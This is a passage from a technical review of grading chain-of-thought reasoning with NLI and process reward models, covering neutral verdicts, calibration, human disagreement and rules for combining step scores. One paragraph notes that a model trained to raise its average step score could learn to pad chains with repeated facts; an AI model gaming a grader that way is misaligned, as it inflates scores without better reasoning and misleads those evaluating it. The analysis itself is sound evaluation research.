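The experiments by Havaldar and colleagues also reveal a source of neutral verdicts that the seven kinds leave out, which is that the NLI model may simply miss a valid inference. They trained the same language model on four standard NLI datasets in turn and tested how often it recognised each kind of entailment:

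| Training data | Implied entailments recognised | Explicit entailments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (the photo-caption corpus) | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 71.4% | 98.3% |

ANLI contains examples that people wrote to make existing models fail, and about 16% of its entailments are implied, compared with 4% to 9% in the other three. Training on the researchers' own dataset helped much more, raising accuracy on that dataset from 77.8% to 90.9% with the usual three labels. Accuracy on the four older datasets changed by little more than one percentage point at most. The new examples are about conversations and social norms, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to formal, medical or legal writing, which many reasoning chains resemble more closely.

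The "implied" label of Kohli and colleagues can be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. Their prompt allows it for a "natural, or motivated next step", which could include a plan or an invented detail that fits the story. The label can also exclude sound steps that rest on expert knowledge. In one clinical case, physicians approved the inference that an emergency was unlikely without fever, blood in the urine or sudden severe pain, but the method found no usable support for it in the earlier text. A doctor can supply the missing medical knowledge, but under the prompt, the labelling model must treat the premise as the only one available.

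### Neutral labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had to decide how to count neutral steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, though they did not use NLI. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a reward model (a model that scores another model's output) to predict those labels. They allowed a neutral label so that they could put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps until they needed the scores.

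Their paper defines the label in two ways. The main text describes neutral steps as ambiguous, such as those that are subtly misleading or are poor suggestions but technically valid. The instructions to the labellers describe a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check, but making no progress towards the solution. An invented fact would be labelled negative under those instructions. Steps that the labellers mark neutral are therefore much less likely to be wrong than steps that are neutral in NLI.

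To compare treatments, the researchers had the reward model choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They counted neutral as either positive or negative, and combined the step scores by taking either their product or their minimum. The figures show how often the chosen solution had the correct answer:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
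| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. With the minimum, the order of the two treatments reverses, by a single problem. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and use the product with neutral as positive in the rest of their work. The experiment is weak evidence that the treatment of neutral doesn't matter for NLI, because most of the neutral steps in it were correct by definition.

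Some later work on reward models keeps the three labels, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as −1, 0 and 1. Other work, including *ScalePRM* (2025) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), labels each step only as correct or incorrect. This removes the neutral class because the grader judges whether a step is correct rather than whether the source supports or contradicts it. A true fact that the source doesn't mention counts as correct, but the grader has to know that it is true.

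### Ungrounded steps in VeriCoT

*VeriCoT* replaces the NLI model with a solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver checks whether the formulas established so far entail it, entail its negation, or entail neither. The last case is the logical counterpart of neutral, but the solver assigns it no probability.

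When a step is neither entailed nor contradicted, VeriCoT searches for extra premises. Suppose we know from the question that Charlie was born in 2005, and a step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The step follows once VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the search fails, VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded". It labels steps that it can't express in logic "untranslatable", which would fit many plans and remarks.

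Whether a step is ungrounded or contradictory depends on which premises the program finds. If the step had wrongly said that Charlie is at most 15, the added premise that Charlie is at most 18 would not contradict it, because anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The step would be ungrounded by the paper's own definitions, although the paper describes it as a contradiction. To get a contradiction, the program would also need a lower limit, such as the fact that somebody born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

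Looking for premises makes a large difference to how many chains pass, because every step in a chain has to pass:

| Dataset | Passed without the search | Passed with the search |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% |

A strict logical grader that counts neutral as failure would therefore reject almost every chain, including many that are missing only an ordinary piece of background knowledge. A language model judged the common-sense premises that the search had added and found 84% to 93% of them acceptable, depending on the dataset.

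Most of the remaining failures are ungrounded steps, which are a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. The published rates imply that chains that failed the check still reached the correct answer about 80% of the time on BioASQ and 79% on LegalBench-SARA, compared with 81.4% and 80.0% for all chains. On ProofWriter, where the puzzles supply nearly all the facts a chain needs, failed chains were correct 61% of the time, compared with 75.8% for all chains.

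In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) split the neutral class into two labels instead of searching for premises. Their verifier marks a step that is neither entailed nor contradicted as "not in context", which fits outside facts and invented claims, or "unverifiable", which fits plans and remarks. The choice between these labels does not affect the answer, because a separate program then derives the answer from the verified steps alone. An outside fact that the chain needs is therefore discarded along with the invented claims.

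## How reliable the probabilities for a single step are

The methods described so far all take the NLI model's three probabilities at face value. Step 3 of the worked chain has an entailment probability of 0.90, and that number could mean three different things:

- **Confidence:** there is a 90% chance that "entailment" is the correct label for the step.
- **Agreement:** 90 out of 100 people would label the step as entailed.
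- **Likelihood:** if the premise is true, there is a 90% chance that the step is true.

These can differ widely. For their ChaosNLI dataset, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Seven people chose entailment and 93 chose neutral. The entailment probability should be 0.07 if it measures agreement, but close to 0 if it measures confidence, because neutral is clearly the majority label. If it measures likelihood, it should probably be above a half, because people who wear headphones are often listening to music.

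In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to rate the likelihood directly with a slider for 61,597 pairs from the photo-caption corpus. Given a man singing into a microphone, the workers put the chance that he is performing a song at 95%, that he is performing in a bar at 14%, and that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. All three pairs are labeled neutral. The average likelihood was 93% for entailment pairs, 43% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions.

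Those averages give a rough way to convert step probabilities into a likelihood:

0.93e + 0.43n + 0.02c.

Step 3 has a probability of 0.88 and step 2 has 0.44. The figure for step 2 carries very little information, because a neutral statement can have almost any likelihood. The averages also come from photo captions, and the averages for reasoning steps may be quite different.

A model does not learn these distinctions from ordinary training labels. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that was the basis of many NLI models at the time, to predict the average likelihood for each label. Its predictions clustered around the three averages and had a correlation of 0.52 with people's estimates. Further training on the individual estimates raised the correlation to 0.68, close to the 0.70 for a second round of human ratings. Even so, one version of the model gave a 72% chance that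 a race car sitting in the pits was going fast.

### Calibration

An NLI model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose we check 100 of its verdicts by hand. It gave 60 of them a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It gave the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 22 of those (55%) are correct. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

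0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

This model is overconfident, so we should read its 0.9 as 0.75. But good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 70% of all steps are entailed, a model that gives every step an entailment probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all three logits by the same number before applying softmax. Earlier, the logits 3.1, −0.1 and −1.5 gave probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). Dividing the logits by 2 gives (0.768, 0.155, 0.077). The most probable label stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change, but the ratio of e to c falls from about 99 to about 10. This greatly changes any score that uses log-odds.

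The right temperature depends on whether the model's probabilities should match the majority label or the full spread of human labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that two widely used NLI models, RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3, were severely overconfident on ChaosNLI. Calibrating them on majority labels still left an error of 10% to 12% against the full spread, because the majority label is the same whether people voted 51 to 49 or unanimously. Treating each majority label as slightly less than certain when choosing the temperature cut the error to 4.16% for RoBERTa-Large and 2.65% for DeBERTa-v3.

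Some current models don't need recalibration. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a general decision model, not built specifically for NLI, with a calibration error of 2.0% straight from training. When its confidence is above 0.9, it is right 97.4% of the time. But its calibration error ranges from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions, so a grader can't assume that good calibration on one kind of text carries over to another.

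### When people disagree

Some disagreement between labellers seems to come from more than carelessness, so collecting more labels would not settle it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each, on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. Careless ratings should scatter around a single value, but for 20% of the pairs the ratings fell into at least two sizeable groups. Allowing for more than one group also tended to improve predictions of ratings that the researchers had held back, which suggests that the groups were real.

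Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared single words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Some of this increase may come from the extra effort of reading a paragraph. Still, people may disagree more about the correct verdict when a grader joins the source and all earlier steps into one long premise.

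The probabilities from NLI models do not reproduce the spread of human opinion. Nie and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence described earlier, which is 0 for identical distributions:

| Compared with the 100 human labels | Photo-caption pairs | MNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Another 100 people (sample of pairs) | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Best NLI model | 0.22 | 0.31 |
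| One third for each label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On pairs from MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, giving every label the same probability came slightly closer to human opinion than any of the models did. The models' accuracy also fell from about 90% on the pairs people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least.

Those models date from 2020 or earlier, but newer ones also struggle with these pairs. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open language models that reason before they answer. After reasoning, the models chose the majority label for 75% to 78% of the caption pairs and 61% to 69% of the MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model trained specifically on NLI, did so for 79% and 64% in 2020.

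Reasoning brought the probabilities of six of the seven models closer to the human labels, but on the MNLI pairs it made five of them less accurate. Chen, Hull and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by the others. On the MNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 8.7% of the variation in distance from the human labels. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model read the text. Asking a language model to reason first may therefore change its answer, but its probabilities still won't reliably indicate how many people would agree.

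### Word overlap and numbers

Reasoning steps repeat many words from earlier steps, which can mislead an NLI model. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models treat a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". On pairs like this, four models mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

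The MNLI training data encouraged the shortcut, with 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. HANS also includes conditional sentences, which matter for chains that make assumptions. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't entail that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT was right about the first kind of case 49% of the time and the second kind 0% of the time. A model with this weakness would accept a chain that assumes The Harbour was the museum's first purchase and later states this as fact.

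Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem, and many later NLI models learn from more varied data. The 2019 scores are therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but they don't show how common it is in current models.

NLI models also did poorly with numbers. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine published models on inferences about quantities, and on average they did no better than always choosing the most common label. A program with explicit rules for quantities beat the best NLI model by 24.2% on numerical tests, but did 8.1% worse on verbal reasoning. These results are also old, though in 2023 Prasad and colleagues still suggested that a calculator could handle arithmetic errors better than their own scores. Even the worked chain requires some numerical reasoning, since step 4 is wrong only because 1962 is not before 1950.

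### Facts and logic in REVEAL

Checking a fact against a document is different from checking whether a conclusion follows from several earlier steps. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL that tests the two separately. It has 1,002 chains, with 3,360 steps, that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. For each step, labellers answered up to four questions:

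- **Relevance:** does the step help to answer the question?
- **Type:** does it state an outside fact, draw an inference, or do both?
- **Attribution:** if it states a fact, does a given Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it or do none of these?
- **Logic:** if it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps?

The logic label assumes the stated facts are true, so a valid inference from a false fact still counts as correct. Agreement between labellers was modest, at 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The main test set leaves out the 18% of chains with a step on which fewer than three of the five labellers agreed, so it probably makes all the verifiers look better than they are.

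Jacovi and colleagues compared an 11-billion-parameter NLI model with language models that they prompted with examples. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so that rare labels count as much as common ones:

| Verifier | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or neither | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (T5, 11B) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
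| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supported a fact, even though the paragraphs averaged 103 words, so a premise of moderate length is not a serious problem in itself. The same model came last at checking logic. It scored only 47.3, while a verifier that approved every inference would score about 44, because about 80% of the inferences were correct. The NLI model rejected too many steps, whereas the language models approved too many.

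The middle column matters for scores that rely on the contradiction probability. Every verifier did worse at separating contradiction from a lack of support than at recognising support, and the NLI model's score was more than 33 points lower. But only 6% of the pairs were contradictions, so a small number of cases have a large effect on this column.

REVEAL also gives a rough idea of how often a step judged neutral is true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted, and found that 21 were true. In 13 of these, the paragraph was relevant, but connecting it to the step took further reasoning or outside knowledge.

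### NLI models and prompted language models

All the verifiers in REVEAL are now old, and there are few direct comparisons on newer ones. Prasad and colleagues made a small one in 2023, in which GPT-3.5-turbo took the place of their NLI model on 50 chains with planted errors. Somers' D was almost the same for both:

| Planted error | NLI model | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 0.89 | 0.86 |
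| Negated statement | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Swapped information | 0.39 | 0.38 |

This comparison may not be fair. The NLI model's figures are identical to those the paper reports for a different set of chains. Both rows of the table are also labelled as measuring contradictions with earlier text, but elsewhere the paper reports a score of only 0.14 for that measure on invented information. The two rows may therefore come from different chains or even different measures.

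A prompted language model does not always label better than an NLI model. Balamurali and Cheng found that an NLI model marked answers about as well as GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed with human markers only 56.2% of the time. However, their task supplied a reference answer and was closer to REVEAL's attribution test than to its logic test.

In 2026, Kohli and colleagues wrote that existing NLI models are "not yet reliable enough" for long, specialist reasoning that draws on several premises, especially in mathematics and medicine. They therefore used language models to assign the NLI labels. Their main experiment compares this with asking the same language models directly whether each segment is sound, so it doesn't show how far NLI models fall short. These are the results for 305 segments of clinical reasoning that physicians had labelled:

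| Model | Direct: sound accepted | Direct: faulty rejected | NLI labels: sound accepted | NLI labels: faulty rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0% | 20.7% | 52.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.5% | 10.3% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 98.8% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 4.1% | 59.4% | 51.0% |

When asked directly, the models accepted almost every segment. With NLI labels and the backward search, they rejected far more of the faulty segments but also about half of the sound ones. Kohli and colleagues consider this a large improvement because their main measure is higher when a model balances rejecting faulty segments with accepting sound ones.

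Much of the change is greater strictness. If a grader accepts and rejects at random, the percentage of sound segments it accepts and the percentage of faulty segments it rejects add up to about 100%, however strict it is. Gemma 4's total was 122% with direct questions and 113% with NLI labels, so the labels made it slightly worse at telling sound segments from faulty ones. GPT-OSS-120B barely changed, and the other two models improved. On olympiad mathematics, the NLI labels clearly reduced the total for both GPT-OSS models and made little difference to the other two.

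### Random errors and shared errors

An error is random, in the sense that matters here, if a mistake on one step tells us nothing about the next. A shared error pushes many steps of a chain in the same direction. An average over many steps reduces random errors but not shared ones, and the other combining rules also treat the two differently. The errors described above can be sorted roughly as follows:

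| Source of error | Mostly random or shared? |
|---|---|
| An unclear pronoun or odd wording in one step | Random |
| A step on which people are evenly split | Random, unless the whole topic is ambiguous |
| Overconfidence | Shared |
| Word overlap | Shared, because steps reuse the same words |
| Numbers | Shared in a chain of calculations |
| Specialist vocabulary | Shared |
| Long premises | Shared, and worse towards the end of the chain |

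*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) gives an extreme example of a shared error. The paper used NLI models to detect requests that combined several questions, testing each request against the same hypothesis. One model, mDeBERTa, gave every request an entailment probability between 0.66 and 0.96, so no threshold could separate the combined requests from the rest. MiniLMv2, a weaker NLI model with better calibration, separated them cleanly.

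An error that affects every chain equally may leave their order unchanged, in which case Somers' D will not detect it. The error still matters if the grader uses a fixed threshold or compares a chain about medicine with one about museum purchases.

Running the same NLI model again won't expose either type of error, because it normally returns the same probabilities for the same text. Rewording a step can expose an error that depends on the step's phrasing. A second NLI model can also help, but it may share the first model's errors. Nie and colleagues found that different models tended to make the same mistakes on pairs where people disagreed.

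## Combining steps by the worst step, the product or an average

The simplest rules for combining step scores take the lowest score, multiply the scores or average them. The results are similar for a short chain of good steps, but they differ more when the chain is long or has one bad step among many good ones.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Golovneva and colleagues use the worst-step rule for both of their NLI scores. One of them, Self-Consistency, compares the steps with each other:

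1 − max c(step i, step j), over all pairs in which step j comes before step i.

The other compares the steps with the source:

1 − max c(step i, source sentence j), over all steps and all source sentences.

ROSCOE treats a contradiction anywhere in the chain as a failure of the whole argument, but it does not apply this reasoning to every score. Faithfulness-Step, which measures how similar the steps are to the source, is an average over the steps.

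In ReCEval, Prasad and colleagues extend the worst-step rule to entailment, on the principle that a chain is only as good as its least correct step. They use the lowest step score on each of three measures: whether a step's stated reasons entail its conclusion, whether the conclusion contradicts earlier text, and whether the step helps reach the answer. The three lowest scores can come from different steps. To choose between several chains, they look for one that scores highest on every measure. If there isn't one, they rank the chains on each measure and pick the chain with the lowest total rank.

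The product rule multiplies the step scores:

e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ.

Lightman and colleagues define the score of a solution as the probability that every step is correct, and calculate it as the product of the step probabilities. Their step probabilities come from a reward model rather than NLI, but the formula can also be applied to entailment probabilities.

The arithmetic mean is (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of the product. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses the geometric mean as "a milder alternative to the min operator", because a low-scoring step makes an error more likely but doesn't prove that the chain is wrong. Its step scores come from a language model's answers rather than from NLI. The model answers a question about each step several times, such as whether the step contradicts earlier ones, and the score is the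 share of favourable answers. If every answer is unfavourable, the step scores 0, and the geometric mean and the minimum are both 0. Softmax probabilities avoid this problem because they are above 0, at least before rounding.

For scores between 0 and 1, the rules always come out in the same order:

product ≤ minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean.

The table applies them to the worked chain, first with e as the step score and then with 1 − c. It also shows the results without step 4, the false claim that the museum bought The Harbour in 1962.

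| Rule | e, full chain | e, without step 4 | 1 − c, full chain | 1 − c, without step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.00017 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The minimum of 1 − c equals 1 − max c, the form that Golovneva and colleagues use, although they would calculate c separately for each pair of sentences. This minimum falls from 0.99 to 0.03 when step 4 is present. The minimum of e hardly changes, because the neutral step 2 has already lowered it to 0.02. If a chain contains even one neutral step, we can learn almost nothing about the other steps from the minimum of e.

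### What probability theory allows

Suppose that each step i of a chain holds with probability pᵢ, and we want the probability that all n steps hold. The chain can't be more likely to hold than its weakest step, so the smallest pᵢ is an upper limit. For the lower limit, the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure. Together these give

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ min pᵢ.

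If each of n steps has probability p of holding, the probability that they all hold is between max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) and p. For ten steps at 0.95, that range is 0.50 to 0.95. The product, 0.60, is the right value if the steps fail independently.

If each step fails in five out of 100 ten-step chains, the number of flawless chains can range from 50, when no chain has more than one failure, to 95, when all the failures fall in the same five chains. Independent failures would leave about 60 flawless, which is the figure the product of the step probabilities gives. A shared cause, such as a topic that the model handles badly, tends to concentrate the failures in a few chains, and then the product is too low.

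A chain can't be more likely to hold than its weakest step, so the worst-step rule gives the highest probability that the step scores allow. The two means are higher still unless all the steps score the same, so neither can be the probability that the whole chain holds. The arithmetic mean does set the lowest possible probability, which for n steps is 1 − n(1 − mean), or 0 if that is negative. With a mean of 0.95, this lower limit is 0.50 for ten steps and 0 for twenty.

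The product doesn't need independence if each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all steps hold) = P(step 1, given the source) × P(step 2, given the source and step 1) × …

This fits a grader that uses the source and all earlier steps as the premise, but not one that compares single sentences or uses only the previous step. It also requires e to measure how likely the step is to be true if the premise is true.

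NLI entailment probabilities usually fail the second condition too, because a neutral step has a low e even though it may well be true. The rough conversion from step probabilities to likelihoods given earlier, which came from photo captions, raises step 2 from 0.02 to 0.44 and step 4 from 0.01 to 0.04. The product for the worked chain then rises about 75-fold, from 0.00017 to 0.013. Both products are low enough to reject the chain, but neither is a trustworthy estimate of its probability.

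### Long chains

If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 after ten steps, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A chain of 36 such steps scores 0.158, slightly less than the 0.163 for a five-step chain with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2, even though only the short chain has a weak step.

The product should fall as a chain gets longer if each step really has a 5% chance of being wrong, because a 50-step chain then probably contains an error. The decline becomes a bias when the NLI model is underconfident and gives about 0.95 to steps that are certainly sound, since each added step then lowers the product without adding any risk of error. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their product score is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

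Calibration errors also compound when step probabilities are multiplied. In the earlier example of temperature scaling, dividing the logits by 2 lowered an entailment probability from 0.95 to 0.77. If the same change applies to all ten steps of a chain, the product falls from 0.60 to 0.07, while the minimum falls only from 0.95 to 0.77.

The worst-step rule has no built-in decline, because a chain of 50 steps at 0.95 still scores 0.95. Its problem with long chains is false alarms. Suppose the NLI model wrongly reports a strong contradiction for 1% of consistent pairs, and these errors are independent. A chain of N steps has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

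1 − 0.99^(N(N − 1)/2).

The check flags 36% of flawless ten-step chains, which have 45 pairs of steps, and 99% of flawless 30-step chains, which have 435. Comparing each step with ten source sentences as well would raise the figure for ten-step chains to 77%. With a joined premise, each step needs only one comparison, so at the same error rate the check would flag 10% of flawless chains with ten steps and 26% of those with 30.

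Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one oddly worded step may seem to contradict several others. By the same probability limits, the share of flawless chains flagged with 45 pairs could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same chains, to 45%, if no chain has more than one.

Averages have the opposite problem, because the effect of a single bad step shrinks as the chain grows. In this table, the good steps all score 0.95 and the bad step scores 0.01:

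| Chain | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good steps | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 9 good steps, 1 bad | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 50 good steps | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 49 good steps, 1 bad | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The 50-step chain with a fatal error has an arithmetic mean of 0.931, which is higher than the mean of a sound chain in which every step scores 0.93.

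Averaging cancels random errors in the step scores, which is the usual argument for it, but it also makes a single bad step harder to detect as the chain gets longer. If the error in each step score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the mean of n steps has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n. A single bad step lowers the mean by 0.94/n, which shrinks faster. The drop is 2.4 standard deviations in a four-step chain, 0.9 in a 25-step chain and 0.5 in a 100-step chain. Averaging works better when a fixed share of the steps is bad, because the drop then stays the same as the chain grows, while the noise shrinks.

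### Deleted steps and padding

Removing or adding steps can also change a chain's score without improving the reasoning. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, shows that if a step is deleted and the remaining scores stay the same, the product always rises unless the deleted step scored exactly 1. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the original geometric mean, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. In Zheng's example, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the 0.7 raises the product by 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, but the geometric mean by only 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865.

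Deleting a step may also change the remaining scores, because later steps may have relied on it. Suppose we delete step 2 of the worked chain, the claim that the museum bought its first painting in 1931. Step 3 now mentions 1931 without any support, so its entailment probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.03. Omitting the source of the date still raises the product, from 0.00017 to 0.00029, because removing the factor of 0.02 raises it more than the drop in step 3's score lowers it. The geometric mean falls from 0.11 to 0.07 and the arithmetic mean from 0.47 to 0.33.

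Zheng tested this with seven process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and not with NLI. For each maths problem, Zheng used a combining rule to choose the best of 32 solutions. Zheng then replaced one of the other solutions with a copy of a leading solution, with a necessary step removed from the copy, scored the copy afresh and checked whether the choice changed. In all 14 combinations of the seven models and two datasets, the choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, ranged from 0.7 to 26.7, and was statistically significant in 11 combinations. The choice also changed more often with the product than with the minimum, by an average of 10.1 points.

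Human judges compared solutions in 200 selected cases where the geometric mean and the product chose differently after a deletion. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and the product's choice in one. In 84 cases the majority had no preference, and in the other two the judges were split. The solutions in each comparison differed in length by design, so the judges' choices may partly reflect a preference for fuller solutions.

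Two rules can choose different solutions without differing in accuracy. With a reward model from the Qwen family and no deleted steps, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems, yet each got 447 answers right. On 500 MATH problems, they chose different solutions for 216, and the product got 372 right against 369 for the geometric mean. Even with hundreds of problems, answer accuracy may not show which rule is better for judging reasoning.

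Padding affects the means most. If the worked chain also repeated six facts from the source, each with an entailment probability of 0.99, its arithmetic mean would rise from 0.47 to 0.78 and its geometric mean from 0.11 to 0.42. The minimum would stay at 0.01, and the product would fall slightly. A model trained to increase its average step score could learn to pad its chains this way.

### Repairs and their costs

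**Length normalisation.** Zheng describes a family of rules that includes both the product and the geometric mean. In a form that gives a score between 0 and 1, it is

exp((log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ) / n^α),

where s₁ to sₙ are the step scores. Setting α to 0 gives the product, and setting it to 1 gives the geometric mean. With α at ½, ten good steps at 0.95 score 0.85 and 50 score 0.70, so the score declines with length much more slowly than the product does. Replacing one of the 50 steps with a bad step at 0.01 lowers the score to 0.37, a much clearer drop than the geometric mean's fall from 0.95 to 0.87. But any α above 0 allows padding to raise the score, and a grader needs labelled chains to choose a good value.

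**Stricter thresholds.** To flag only 5% of flawless 30-step chains, an all-pairs check would need a false alarm rate of about one in 8,500 per pair. A higher threshold for contradiction reduces false alarms but also misses real contradictions that the NLI model is less sure of. The right threshold also varies with the scorer and the text. Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong if their reward model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, because the model tended to favour positive labels. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 0.5 for its main tests of step validity, but lowered it to 0.25, partly on the basis of human checks, to estimate how often models reached correct answers through faulty steps.

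A grader could require at least two contradictory pairs before flagging a chain. With the same 1% error rate, this would cut false alarms on ten-step chains from 36% to 7%, but it would still flag 93% of flawless 30-step chains. It would catch step 4 of the worked chain, which conflicts with both step 1 and step 3, but miss an error that conflicts with only one other sentence.

Comparing each step only with the one before it reduces the number of pairs in a 30-step chain from 435 to 29, and the chance of at least one false alarm from 99% to 25%. But it also makes contradictions harder to detect. Prasad and colleagues found that ReCEval's Somers' D for planted negations was 0.90 when it checked all the earlier steps and 0.79 when it checked only the previous one. Changing the size of the steps doesn't solve the problem either. Somers' D for swapped information was 0.38 with sentences as steps,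 0.28 with smaller units and 0.13 with the whole chain as one step.

A grader can calibrate for length by comparing each chain's score with the scores of sound chains of similar length. If sound 20-step chains usually have a product of about 0.36, that score is ordinary for a 20-step chain, though it would be unusually low for a five-step one. This method requires enough labelled chains of every length, from the same subject and ideally the same model. It can also remove useful information, because longer chains have more opportunities for error and may be wrong more often.

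### Measured comparisons

Most direct comparisons of these rules come from research on reward models and prompted language models, and none of those below uses NLI. They show how the rules perform when step scores are imperfect, but an NLI model's errors may follow a different pattern.

Many of the comparisons test how well a rule chooses one solution from several for the same problem. The product and the minimum differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on this test in the experiment by Lightman and colleagues described earlier. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and arithmetic mean. The maximum did poorly, as expected, since one good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper uses the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

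The geometric mean was best or nearly best in *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images and chooses one of eight solutions. Its step scores run from −1 to 1, like the signed step score e − c, so it first rescales them from 0 to 1 and adds a small constant to avoid zeros. This method gives the worked chain a score of about 0.31. In the paper, simpler rules, such as the share of correct steps or how far the chain gets before its first error, generally gave similar results.

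Xia and colleagues tested a different task, separating sound solutions from faulty ones. All 159 of their solutions reached the correct answer, but 83 contained a wrong step. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sound solution scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Somers' D equals 2 × AUC − 1. They report that the minimum beat both means by a large margin. Across seven versions of their scorer, the minimum led the geometric mean by an average of 4.9 percentage points.

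The minimum's true lead is probably smaller. Its figures in this comparison are identical to the paper's results for a different task, finding the faulty step within a solution. The paper's main results for judging whole solutions with the minimum are mostly lower. With those figures, the minimum leads the geometric mean by 2.4 points on average, and the geometric mean is slightly ahead for one of the seven versions. The arithmetic mean's figures are also identical to those from an experiment on how to count neutral steps, so they are not reliable evidence about averaging.

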